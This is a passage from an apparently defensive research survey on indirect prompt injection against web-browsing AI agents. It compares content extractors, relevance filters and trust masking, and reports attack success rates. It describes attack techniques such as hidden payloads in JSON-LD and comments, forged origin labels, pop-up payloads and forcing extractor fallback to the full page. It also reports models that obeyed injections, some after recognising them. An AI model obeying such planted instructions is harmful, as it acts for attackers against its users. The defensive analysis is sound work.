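The raw response, HTML and plain text differ partly in which injections they contain, but the paper does not report how many of the 100 were still present in each. The raw response should contain nearly all of them, HTML lacks those in the headers, and plain text lacks more. Beautiful Soup, the library that produced the plain text, ignores comments and stylesheets by default when extracting text. Since version 4.9.0 it has also excluded the contents of scripts, according to its developer, Richardson (2021). That would remove injections in JSON-LD, which sits inside a script tag.

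The percentages in the table therefore combine the survival rate with the compliance rate. If, hypothetically, only 40 of the 100 injections had survived flattening, the 51 successes would come from 520 runs that contained an injection, and the compliance rate would be 9.8% instead of 3.9%. So the table probably understates how much more readily models obey an injection that reaches them as plain text. But the low rate for snapshots might also partly reflect missing injections, which would make the true difference smaller.

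Plain text is also shorter than HTML, so a 20-word injection makes up a larger share of it, and a model may give the injection more weight for that reason alone. Snapshots are a partial check on this. Their low error rate suggests that they were much shorter than the HTML, yet models followed the injections in them no more often.

Another possible cause is that structured formats separate one piece of text from the next, whether or not anything is hidden. *ToolHazard* (2026) offers some support for this. It placed injections in the data that simulated tools returned to an agent, and compared free-form text with JSON and YAML, which name each field. With everything else the same, attacks succeeded substantially more often in free-form text. The field names did not reveal that anything was hidden, so the lower success rate in JSON and YAML seems to have come from the boundaries between fields.

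*ToolHazard* also found that injections in later fields of a tool's response succeeded more often. This could matter for extraction, because removing the comments and footer below an article puts the article's last sentences at the end of the page text. But the type of attack also mattered a great deal in the same benchmark, where the success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1.2% to 59.1% across six ways of presenting the same kind of malicious task.

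### What this means for an extractor

The four-form experiment tested flattening, not main-content extraction. It also involved only a single summary without tools, so it can't show whether an agent that obeyed an injection would then take a harmful action.

Even so, the results suggest that the risk depends on what the agent received before the extractor was added. If a developer already flattens pages to plain text, the styles and class names are gone before extraction. The extractor may still remove some context, because an odd instruction in a footer stands out less without the rest of the footer, but it also removes injections.

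A developer who switches from HTML to extracted text is taking a bigger risk. Based on the completed runs, the extractor would have to remove about two-thirds of the injections that succeed in flattened text to bring the success rate down to that of HTML. It might do this if most of them were in menus and footers, but not if they were in the article.

Extractors can also output HTML or Markdown, though Readability's HTML, like plain text, lacks the page's inline styles. Markdown's headings and lists may preserve some useful boundaries between passages. But Markdown has no standard way to record that a line was white or off-screen, so it probably reveals little more about hidden text than plain text does. Neither Khodayari and colleagues nor *ToolHazard* tested Markdown.

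### Models that ignore the signs

Keeping the markup helps only if the model uses it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed GitHub attacks to models as raw Markdown, which kept the marks around each HTML comment. Those marks are some of the plainest signs available. Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted and had four simulated tools, including one for running commands.

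OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the one small model that obeyed, did so despite the marks. Of the four that never obeyed, Claude Haiku 5.5 pointed out the injection in 12 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 24, while Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22. An empty answer stops the attack, but the agent also fails at its real task.

The comparison runs removed each comment completely. The researchers did not test a version that kept the words and deleted only the comment marks, so the results don't show whether the marks protected the other four models.

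In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that marking text as a comment does not reliably keep it from influencing a model. When they added a malicious comment to a file that tells an agent how to use its tools, it influenced both models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. Llama 4 Scout also obeyed injections in metadata and comments when Verma and Yadav gave it the HTML.

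In six runs, Khodayari and colleagues saw a model identify an injection and follow it anyway, for example by switching to German. A structured format doesn't reliably protect an agent either. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) used automated optimization to attack an agent that read pages as accessibility trees, and succeeded in at least 83% of attempts on each of five websites.

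### Labels for origin and visibility

Software could state the important facts about each passage in the extracted text, so that the model doesn't have to infer them from markup. On the hiking club's page, it could label one passage as a visitor's comment, another as an advert and a third as invisible on the screen. It would have to collect this information before converting the page to plain text. A browser can supply the final styles, which software can use to work out whether text is visible, and an iframe's address shows where its contents came from. It is harder to tell who wrote a passage in the page's own HTML, because the software has to rely on the site's markup.

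Some platforms provide this information directly. GitHub reports whether the author of a post is an owner, member or outsider, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* recommends that projects remove hidden text based on who wrote it, not its format. The study confirmed hidden text for AI systems in issues, pull requests and comments, and two-thirds of it came from projects coordinating their own agents. Deleting all hidden text would stop the attacks but break those projects' workflows.

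On most web pages, software that can detect a hidden line might as well delete it. Labels are more useful for text that the agent needs but shouldn't fully trust, such as product reviews and forum replies. Without a label, the model may not be able to distinguish them from the site's own text.

However, a page can contain fake labels. Some of the GitHub attacks did something similar by posing as official notes to the project's agent, and gpt-5.6-luna followed four of the eight that tried to forge an agent's verdict. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested text that imitates the structure around it, so that the model treats an attacker's data as a separate, trusted field. Without a defence, this worked in 31% to 43% of cases on JSON, depending on the model, and in 33% to 100% on lists of page elements.

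Software can make labels harder to forge in two ways:

- It can add a random code to each genuine label and instruct the model to trust only labels with that code. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* tested this on JSON. An attacker who writes the page in advance cannot know the code.
- It can escape the page's text, which means replacing the characters that labels use with harmless substitutes. The choice of characters matters. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) applied standard HTML escaping, which changes angle brackets but leaves Markdown symbols alone. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of one group of fake angle-bracket markers from 56% to 12%, while fake Markdown markers stayed at 88%.

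A more thorough solution keeps the labels out of the text. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a model that receives the origin of each piece of text as a separate input, so it doesn't have to infer the origin from the words. This requires changing the model's architecture and retraining it, which a developer who rents a closed model cannot do. To help with web pages, the method would also need finer categories, because a single category for external content would cover both the club's news and a stranger's comment.

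Labels can also help injection detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), labeling text as coming from a tool cut one detector's false-alarm rate on harmless tool output from 28.6% to 10.6% in one benchmark.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out whether lost signs make injections more effective, researchers would need to change the signs and keep everything else the same. They could take pages with an injection in the article, hide it with a style rule in half of them, and run each page through an extractor. Each model would then read the extracted article in four versions:

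1. plain text
2. plain text with a label on each paragraph that gives its origin and visibility
3. plain text with a label of the same length that gives only the paragraph's number
4. the article's HTML, with its styles

The researchers would have to check that every version contained the injection in the same place, and use models whose context windows could hold all four. They would also need copies of the pages without the injection, to see whether the models did the same thing anyway.

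If models obey hidden injections less often with the informative labels than with the numbered ones, the signs of hiding matter. If the numbered labels work just as well, the benefit comes from separating the paragraphs. If visible injections also succeed more often in plain text than in HTML, losing the signs of hiding can't be the full explanation, because visible injections have no such signs in HTML either.

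Such a test would have to be large because successes are rare. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 2% compliance rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,100 independent runs per version. Khodayari and colleagues had 1,300 runs per form, but these reused only 100 injections and so were not fully independent. A new study would need many more distinct injections.

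## What information does the agent lose?

Main-content extraction removes useful text along with injections, so developers have to weigh the protection against that loss. Good extractors lose little useful text on news articles but much more on forums and shop pages, where the lines they drop include many that help a reader decide what to believe.

### Precision, recall and edit similarity

Researchers score an extractor by comparing its output with a reference copy of the page's main content that people or language models have marked. Precision is the share of the output that belongs to the main content. Recall is the share of the main content that appears in the output.

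$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{main-content words in the output}}{\text{all words in the output}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{main-content words in the output}}{\text{all main-content words on the page}}$$

The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the hiking club's news is 200 words long and ends with a ten-word line: "Update, 3 May: the bridge has reopened to walkers today." The table compares two possible outputs.

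| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The news without the update, plus 10 words from the sponsored box | 95% | 95% | 0.95 |
| All of the news, plus 40 words from the menu and footer | 83% | 100% | 0.91 |

A user who asks whether the bridge is open gets the wrong answer from the output with the higher F1 score. F1 weights every word equally, so losing the update lowers the score no more than losing ten words about the weather. Averaging over thousands of pages makes such losses even harder to notice.

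Some scoring schemes penalize missing text even less. In *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a tool for cleaning web pages for model training, a language model grades each extraction from 0 to 2 on three measures, and the final score is the average of the three grades. An empty extraction from a page that has an article gets 0 for recall but 2 on each of the other measures, which is two-thirds of the maximum score.

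For code and formulas, where single characters matter, researchers often use edit similarity:

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and the formula uses the smallest number of edits that turns one string into the other. If an extractor changes "x <= 10" to "x < 10", that is one edit in seven characters, so the similarity is 0.86. The score is fairly high even though the condition now excludes 10.

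### How accurate are current extractors?

The Shanghai laboratory that developed Dripper and MinerU-HTML also built a benchmark, WebMainBench, from nearly 8,000 web pages. The table combines Liu and colleagues' results for Dripper, Ma and colleagues' results for MinerU-HTML, and a separate comparison by Foley (2026) in *WCXB*.

| Test | Dripper | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
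| WebMainBench, F1 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.636–0.640 | 0.623–0.629 |
| Older benchmarks combined, F1 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.723 |
| Foley's benchmark, F1 | – | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Code, edit similarity | – | 0.909 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Formulas, edit similarity | – | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.678 |
| Tables, tree similarity | – | 0.739 | 0.341 | 0.023 |

The F1 scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the laboratory counts matching runs of five words, while Foley uses a more lenient measure that counts single words in any order.

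The two language-model extractors lead Trafilatura by 0.18 or more on their developers' own benchmark but by only 0.02 to 0.04 on other benchmarks. One likely reason is that the developers wrote the rules for what counts as main content in both their benchmark and the models' training data. The older benchmarks also mostly use plain text as the reference, so preserving the layout of tables and code doesn't improve an extractor's score.

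The last three rows come from 545 pages chosen because they are rich in code, formulas or tables. For tables, Ma and colleagues used a variant of edit similarity that compares the arrangement of rows and cells. Resiliparse's scores are very low partly because it loses formatting rather than words. It often drops the marks that separate code from the surrounding text, and it puts only spaces between the columns of a table.

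An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that much of the tables' content does survive. They trained a separate language model on each extractor's output from pages with tables, then asked the models questions about other tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText, which usually removes tables altogether. Trafilatura formats tables in Markdown but sometimes leaves cells empty.

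Losing formatting can change the meaning of the text an agent reads. If Resiliparse merges two columns of a price list, the agent may not be able to tell which price belongs to which size. Trafilatura often strips the indentation from code, and in Python indentation determines which commands belong together.

### Missing phrases

Foley also took particular phrases of three to eight words and checked whether the output included those from the main content and left out those from boilerplate.

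| Extractor | Boilerplate phrases kept | Main-content phrases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Goose3, a cautious article extractor | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| Trafilatura | 6.6% | 30.5% |
| Readability | 7.5% | 32.6% |
| Resiliparse | 22.8% | 25.5% |

Trafilatura thus lost three in ten of the phrases that a correct extraction should contain, although its average F1 was 0.79.

These percentages also give a rough estimate of the survival rate *s* in the ASR formula. The invented example in the first section assumed that 5% of payloads in boilerplate and 95% of those in main content survive. For Trafilatura, 5% looks about right and 95% too high, at least on a mix of page types. But payloads are usually full sentences, which extractors keep more readily than short fragments. Losing main content is a poor defence, because the agent loses useful text at a similar rate and an attacker can test which wording gets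 through.

Goose3 shows the trade-off most clearly. It lets through about a third as much boilerplate as Trafilatura, but loses half the required phrases.

### Disagreement between extractors

Most of the pages that passed Li and colleagues' quality filters did so with only one of the three extractors. Which extractor worked depended partly on the website. On about a quarter of the websites with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages. An agent that always uses the same extractor may therefore repeatedly get poor text from the same sites.

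Ma and colleagues compared MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura on 10,000 web pages and had a language model choose the better output. After they weighted the sample to match the wider web, MinerU-HTML won 72% of the comparisons. Trafilatura dropped most of the body text from one page and the title and author of a dissertation from another, while MinerU-HTML sometimes missed parts of the main content that Trafilatura kept.

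Machine-made trap pages are an extreme case. Some site owners use a program called Iocaine to lead AI companies' crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages, which contain a title, metadata and links but no article. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three extraction methods on 2,000 of these pages. Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of them. Resiliparse kept the link text, a median of 1,050 characters per page, and so did a simple conversion of the full page. On pages from another trap program, Nepenthes, which generates paragraphs of nonsense, all three methods kept similar amounts of text.

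Trafilatura's empty result is the best one here because the maze contains nothing worth reading. But an extractor that rejects pages made up of links may also reject a useful directory.

### Losses by page type

Foley's benchmark sorts pages by their structure. The table gives F1 scores on 1,497 of them. The last column is for Foley's own extractor, rs-trafilatura, which predicts a page's type and then applies rules for that type.

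| Page type | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | MinerU-HTML | rs-trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.924 | 0.871 | 0.928 | 0.932 |
| Documentation | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.931 |
| Service page, such as a company's sales page | 0.751 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.843 |
| Forum | 0.575 | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| List of articles, courses or reviews | 0.550 | 0.620 | 0.710 | 0.704 |
| Shop, single product | 0.562 | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.670 |
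| Shop, category page | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

Foley tuned rs-trafilatura on these same pages, which favours it, but it also beat Trafilatura by 0.903 to 0.841 on 511 pages that Foley held out. Each type other than articles has only 91 to 165 pages, so small differences within a row mean little. The drop from articles to shops is too large to be chance.

Extractors work best on articles and documentation because the text usually sits in one container. On documentation pages, they often include the table of contents from the sidebar. An agent that looks up a command also needs the code examples, but these make up so little of the text that losing them barely lowers an extractor's score.

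Many online shops store a product's description in JSON-LD, which an extractor misses if it reads only the page's elements. Category pages mix the products with filter panels, which makes the products harder to extract. A developer could recover the missing descriptions by reading the JSON-LD too, but that would also expose the agent to injections placed there. Structured data, most of it JSON-LD, held 13% of the injections in the largest public count.

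On forum pages, extractors that treat any element with "comment" in its class name as boilerplate delete the discussion. On the conversation pages in WebMainBench, Readability scored 0.465, lower than the 0.551 of html2text, which converts the whole page without selecting anything. Dripper scored 0.854. Better extractors therefore keep more of what strangers write, including any payloads.

Foley's benchmark has no category for search results, but a results page is built much like a list of articles. An extractor that looks for a single best element may return only one result. The page-reading tool in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a project on training research agents, also removes all links because their addresses use many tokens. An agent using this tool could read the titles of the results but would have no addresses to open.

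**Web applications** are nearly empty until their scripts run. Foley included 23 of them and counted an empty output as correct, since the HTML contained no main content. Loading the page in a browser doesn't always help. Cloudflare's documentation for a service that does this, *markdown endpoint*, says that pages heavy in JavaScript may still come back empty or incomplete with the default settings.

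### Losses that affect trust

Much of the text that helps readers judge how far to trust a page is short and separate from the paragraphs, so extractors tend to treat it as boilerplate. The tool in *SynPlanResearch-R1* removes fragments of fewer than ten words, which would include most dates, most bylines and a label such as "Sponsored". jusText removes short blocks that contain links, including a byline that links to the author's profile.

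Some developers remove these labels deliberately. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025), which describes a page-cleaning method, lists "Advertisement", "Sponsored", "Affiliate Disclosure" and "Disclaimer" among its examples of boilerplate. If a cleaning step removes the label from a sponsored article but keeps the article, the agent receives an advert that looks like journalism.

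*Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), which compiles texts for training disinformation detectors, also removed such information, but by hand. It cut reader comments, some information about authors, and disclaimers, including a notice that a website's contents were one doctor's opinions. This makes sense for a detector that should learn from the writing itself, but an agent answering a health question would benefit from the notice.

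Liu and colleagues told their annotators to exclude usernames and timestamps from forum posts because software generates them. An extractor can therefore get a perfect score while dropping who wrote each post and when. The agent then can't tell whether five recommendations come from five people or one.

The agent can also lose replies that correct or dispute a post. Suppose the club reports that a bridge is closed, and a hiker comments that a second one is closed too. An extractor that drops comments to keep out strangers' instructions also drops this correction. On a review site, it could remove a customer's warning that a product is fake but keep the seller's description.

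Some of these losses may affect models' judgments less than people's. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested how seven models that read images judge the credibility of news pages, changing one feature at a time. The brand and the web address had clear effects, but the byline, the sources named in the text and the page's design mostly did not. An agent usually has the address of the page it fetched, so it would keep one of the cues these models rely on. But a model that ignores bylines may be judging credibility badly, and the experiment did not cover corrections, advertising labels or replies.

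None of the benchmark scores above measures these losses separately. Foley's reference data records each page's author and date where known, but the F1 scores cover only the main text.

### Why acting agents need more than the article

If a user asks an agent to book a place on one of the club's guided walks, the agent has to find the booking page in the menu, choose a date, fill in a form and press a button. Main-content extraction removes most of these elements, and plain text also lacks the references the agent needs to specify which element the browser should click.

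Extractor developers count removing a login form as success. *ReScraper* treats a login form as having no main content, so its scoring rules give an empty output full marks, but the form is the most important part of the page for an agent that has to log in.

Agents that act on web pages usually receive an accessibility tree, HTML or a screenshot. The tree focuses on the elements a user can operate and omits some of the page's structure. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that more capable models completed more tasks with HTML than with the tree.

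Article extraction thus suits only reading agents, and not all of them, since some may need a link to the second page of a discussion. A developer could give the agent extracted text while it reads and the full set of controls when it acts, but this would protect it only during the reading steps. Once it opened the booking page, a payload in a menu or beside a button could reach the model again.

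### Falling back to the full page

Extraction sometimes fails, so a developer may want the tool to return the whole page when the extracted text is empty or very short. This can give the agent the text it needs to answer, but it also restores what the extractor was meant to remove. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, lists menus, cookie notices, adverts, related links and footers among the things a tool reading live pages may return.

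In Chen and colleagues' tests of IndexLM, converting whole pages to Markdown preserved 94% of the main content, but only 34% of the output was main content. The largest version of IndexLM preserved 92% of the main content, and 86% of its output was main content.

Returning raw HTML is worse. In *PIXELRAG* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from web pages, raw HTML gave less accurate answers than Trafilatura's text on nearly every benchmark, because the tags overwhelmed the model. Raw HTML also keeps the carriers that flattening removes.

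For an attacker who can write only in a footer or a sponsored box, the fallback reopens a lost route. If Trafilatura normally lets through 6.6% of boilerplate, as in Foley's test, and the tool returns the full page in one case out of ten, the average survival rate rises to about 16%:

$$0.9 \times 6.6\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 15.9\%$$

The one-in-ten failure rate is hypothetical, but even rare failures have a large effect because nearly everything gets through when they happen. The fallback would also undo Trafilatura's success on the Iocaine pages by giving the agent the links into the maze.

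An attacker who controls the page's markup can make extraction fail by splitting the article into tiny blocks or using a script to load it. The extractor then finds nothing, and the tool returns the full page. The attacker could put the payload in the article instead, but making extraction fail lets them keep it where visitors rarely look.

A fallback misses many of the failures it should correct. If an extractor returns one search result out of ten, or an article without its correction, the output may be long enough to look normal, in which case the agent gets neither the missing text nor a warning.

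One safer fallback than returning the whole page is to pass it to another extractor. Liu and colleagues use Trafilatura when a page is too long for Dripper or the model finds no main content, which raised the F1 score on WebMainBench from 0.878 to 0.893. The site's owner can still influence which extractor handles the page by making the page longer. *PACE* (2026) reduces the need for a fallback by creating separate extraction rules for each publisher, which can also cover tables and metadata such as dates.

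If every extractor fails, the tool can report the failure to the agent rather than silently switching to the full page. The agent could then look for another source, or read a sanitized copy of the full page while its email and payment tools are switched off.

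## Does filtering by relevance or by trust work better?

Instead of extracting the main content, developers can filter a page by relevance, keeping what the user's task seems to need, or by trust, hiding whatever the site's owner can't vouch for. The main tests of these two filters used different sites, models and attacks, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Trust filtering has the stronger design, because software can decide what to hide without reading the attacker's words. But it requires accurate labels and an honest site owner, whereas a relevance filter can run on any page.

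### Picking lines by relevance

Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025), in *FocusAgent*, describe an agent that reads pages as accessibility trees. Before each action, a small model shortens the tree:

1. Software numbers every line of the tree.
2. The small model receives the user's task and the numbered tree. It reasons about which lines the agent needs next, then lists ranges such as 57 to 77.
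3. Software deletes all the other lines and leaves a note saying how many are missing.
4. The main model reads what is left and chooses an action, such as a click.

In one example, the task was to order six watches from a company's hardware store. The small model kept the shopping cart and the link to the hardware section, and dropped the sections for office supplies and software. An article extractor would probably have removed the cart and the link, so filtering with a small model is better suited to agents that take actions on a page.

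The small model is instructed to keep a line when in doubt. On 114 tasks on a Reddit-style forum, the agent completed 52.6% with this instruction, 47.8% when the small model was told to discard lines freely, and 39.5% when the prompt gave no advice on doubtful lines. Simpler filters, which compare chunks of the page with the task's wording, tend to lose elements that the agent needs but the task doesn't mention.

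The small model still has to read the whole page, so the filter saves money only if it removes enough text. If the small model costs $0.40 per million tokens and the main model costs $2, as in the study, the break-even point is

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{price of small model}}{\text{price of main model}} = \frac{0.40}{2} = 20\%$$

The filter removed between half and two-thirds of the text. Kerboua and colleagues tested the agent with and without it on WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop, a forum and a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab. With GPT-4.1 as the main model and GPT-4.1 mini as the filter, the share of completed tasks fell from 36.5% to 32.3%. With the newer GPT-5 mini as the filter, it rose to 39.6%. Both changes could be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's completion rate fell from 44.6% to 39.9%, and most of its failures came from the filter removing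 too much. Its largest drop was on the shop's administration pages, from 57.7% without the filter to 39.7% with it.

### Banners and pop-ups

Kerboua and colleagues tested the filter's security on the same 114 forum tasks. Two attacks instructed the agent to visit another address and succeeded if it tried to go there. One put the instruction in the description of a banner image, and the other put it in a pop-up, including the label of the close button. A third attack used a banner to replace the user's task with a similar one.

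The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. Without an attack, the agent completed 51.8% of the tasks, both with and without the filter.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, warning only | ASR, filter and warning | Tasks completed, filter and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 32.4% | 32.1% | 0.9% | 42.1% |
| Pop-up | 90.4% | 73.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Banner imitating the user's task | 66.4% | 44.7% | 0.9% | 47.4% |

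An ASR of 0.9% is one task in 114. The warning alone barely helped against the ordinary banner, so the filter made most of the difference. But the filter didn't select by relevance alone, because its prompt also warned the small model about attacks and told it to remove malicious content. There are no attack results for the filter without this warning, so it's unclear how much of the protection came from judging relevance and how much from recognizing attacks.

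The 2.0% in the pop-up row shows a different problem. The filter removed the close button because its label contained the payload, so the agent could neither see the pop-up nor close it. The pop-up still covered the page and blocked the agent's clicks, because the filter had changed only the agent's copy of the page.

Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing the payload from the label and leaving the button in place. One of their other formats would do roughly that, since it keeps the reference number and role of each deleted line, so the agent would see a button without a label. They tested this format only without attacks. The agent completed slightly more office tasks with it than with full deletion (53.9% against 51.5%), but the format removed only 22% of the text, barely above the break-even point.

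The few banner attacks that got past the filter mostly happened on nearly empty pages. When the agent opened a missing page or a single image, the payload made up most of the text, and the small model had little else to keep.

The low ASR may not hold for other models or attacks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the filter's benefit depended on the model in Kerboua and colleagues' tests. With a warning and no filter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed none of the banner or pop-up attacks and completed 20.2% of the pop-up tasks, compared with 1.8% with the filter. Hiding the close button does more harm than good for a model that can resist the payload without the filter.

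The attackers also did not revise their attacks after seeing the filter work, even the imitation banner, which was meant to be harder for a relevance filter to reject. All the payloads were in banners and pop-ups, which the forum tasks did not require. If a user wants a summary of a post that contains the payload, a relevance filter has to keep the text the payload is in. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' browser-agent dataset, most of the injections were in posts, documents and messages.

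### A filter that reads the payload

A model has to read text to judge whether it is relevant, so the payload may influence the filter as well as the agent. An attacker who can guess the task, which is often easy on a shop page, can also write text that looks relevant to it.

As with extractors that use language models, the damage a hijacked filter can do depends on what it can output. In FocusAgent, software uses only the line numbers the small model outputs and discards its reasoning, so a hijacked filter could choose the wrong lines but could not write an instruction of its own. A filter that writes a summary could write one, and the main model may give the summary more weight than page text because it comes from another part of the same system.

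### Masking by trust

Nikolić and colleagues take a different approach and never show untrusted text to the main model. Their method, Untrusted Content Masking, works as follows:

1. The site's owner labels the parts of the DOM that hold untrusted content, such as reviews or usernames.
2. A script hides each labelled element and puts a placeholder there, with a name such as "review:2". It does the same for elements that appear later.
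3. The main model sees the rest of the page as usual, with placeholders where the untrusted text was.
4. If it needs information from a hidden element, it sends that element's name and a question to a separate, isolated model. It also specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list.
5. The isolated model reads only that element. Software checks that the answer has the right type and passes on nothing else.

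Suppose a user wants to know whether buyers say a hiking boot leaks. The main model can send each review to an isolated model with the question "Does this review mention a leak?" If a review contains an instruction to visit another site, it may mislead the isolated model. But the main model receives only a yes or a no, which can't carry the instruction.

With a placeholder, the agent can also see that an element is there and click it if it is a link or a button. This could help with pop-ups like those that stalled FocusAgent, though Nikolić and colleagues did not test that case. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes a similar approach where variables replace the untrusted text in a page's accessibility tree. Its example is a forum post that contains an injection.

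Nikolić and colleagues measured masking's effect on ordinary work by building ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and writing ten tasks for each. Half the tasks required untrusted text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking multiplied the typical cost of a task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and on whether the task required untrusted text. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to read.

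The method had more trouble on GitLab, where four of 41 kinds of task needed free text, such as the name of a project's top contributor, from a hidden element. For these, the isolated model could return a sentence if the user approved it. That restored the lost performance, but protection then depended on the user noticing a malicious answer.

The team tested security with WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team changed the task to require the agent to read the GitLab issue containing the payload, and had another model revise payloads that failed. The 12 attacks had goals such as deleting a project or giving an attacker access to it.

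| Defence for Claude Sonnet 4 | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Warning prompt | 8% |
| Masking | 0% |
| Masking, with the issue text wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% |

With 12 attacks, 17% is only about two successes, so the drop to zero is weak evidence by itself. The design is a stronger reason to expect protection, because the hidden text never reaches the main model, however well the attacker words it. But this depends on correct labels, since one wrong label in the last row let some attacks through again. The remaining protection in that case may have come from the warning about hostile content in the agent's instructions.

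### Who supplies the labels?

Labelling a site by hand takes modest effort. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, and each rule matches all elements of one kind. But most sites have no such labels, so the team also tested whether a model could infer them.

The researchers first replaced all the text on a page with notes of its length and removed revealing addresses, leaving the tags and class names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposed rules from this skeleton, which contains no sentences an attacker could use to influence the model. Measured against hand-made labels, the rules missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab, and they also hid some trusted content. These results would be good for an ordinary classifier, but the security guarantee requires every untrusted element to be labelled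 correctly, and one missed type can expose the agent to many pieces of untrusted text.

Even perfect labels protect the agent only if the site's owner is honest. Nikolić and colleagues defend the assumption that owners are honest by noting that half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of them run by established organizations. They suggest that a browser could keep a list of trusted sites and use weaker defences elsewhere.

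That would suit an agent that books hotels or manages code on well-known sites, but it suits a research agent less well, because search results can lead to any site. Site operators supplied about four-fifths of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl, though few were meant to harm users. The owner of the fake Python documentation site that Zscaler studied, however, was the attacker. A trust filter that accepted the owner's word would have let the agent read the whole site.

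### What a typed answer can get wrong

An answer can have the right type and still be false. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it asks an isolated model "Is this project name dotfiles?" for each one and stops at the first yes. If an attacker's project name tricks the isolated model into answering yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project.

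The team looked for such weaknesses by having a model play an attacker who could choose every answer within the permitted types. Most of the harm it found was wasted effort, such as making the agent repeat a completed step. The two security problems were making the agent choose the wrong project and making it add the wrong user. One possible remedy is to ask about every candidate and treat a second yes as a sign of tampering.

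Reviews are harder to corrupt in bulk because the isolated model reads each one separately. A payload in one review can falsify the answer about that review but not the others. But someone who posts many fake reviews can still change the overall result, even if none of the reviews contains instructions.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, object that the main model can use a typed answer in any way. In their agent, the main model must write a short program before any model reads the hidden text. The program specifies the questions for the isolated model and what to do with the answers.

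Suppose a shop owner wants to copy a review into a product's description field, but the review contains an instruction to put it in the title field. The program has already set the destination, and software pastes the review without showing it to the main model. The instruction therefore ends up as harmless text in the description.

This method also allows free text without asking the user. Choudhary and colleagues found that their agent requested free text in 47.6% of its questions, and they argue that typed answers are too limited for common tasks. The figure may overstate the need for free text, since their agent could request it at any time and Nikolić and colleagues' agents completed most tasks without it.

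In 6,000 runs on WebArena with three models from 2026, the agent completed 53.55% of tasks and took about three times as long as an agent that saw the whole page, which completed 55.12%. The runs contained no planted attacks, so the security claim rests on the design and, again, on correct labels.

### One page under three rules

Suppose a shop's page for a hiking boot has a product description, a customer review and an advert for another brand. One user asks what the boot is made of, and another asks whether buyers say it leaks. The table shows what each rule would probably do.

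| Part of the page | Main content | Relevance: "What is it made of?" | Relevance: "Do buyers say it leaks?" | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | kept | kept | may be dropped | kept if the shop wrote it |
| Customer's review | depends on the extractor | usually dropped | kept | hidden, with typed answers available |
| Advert | usually dropped | dropped | dropped | hidden |

All three rules keep the advert's text from the agent, so a developer who worries only about adverts gains little from the more demanding ones.

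The methods differ most in how they handle the review. An extractor keeps or drops it based on the page's markup and the length of the text, whatever the user asked. A relevance filter protects the first user by dropping the review, but it gives the second user's agent the full text, along with any payload. Masking blocks an instruction in both cases and still lets the agent find out whether the review mentions a leak.

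The description is harder to classify because on a marketplace the seller writes it. An extractor would keep it, and so would a relevance filter for the first user. Whether masking hides it depends on which text the designer chose to trust. Nikolić and colleagues trust a shop's official descriptions but not listings from third parties. Choudhary and colleagues are stricter and hide all product names, images and descriptions on their test shop. As a result, their agent had to ask about almost everything it might buy, although about three-quarters of its questions on that site needed only a typed answer.

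None of the rules detects a plain lie. If the reviewer falsely writes that the boot never leaks, the relevance filter keeps the sentence, an extractor may keep it too, and the isolated model correctly reports that the review mentions no leak.

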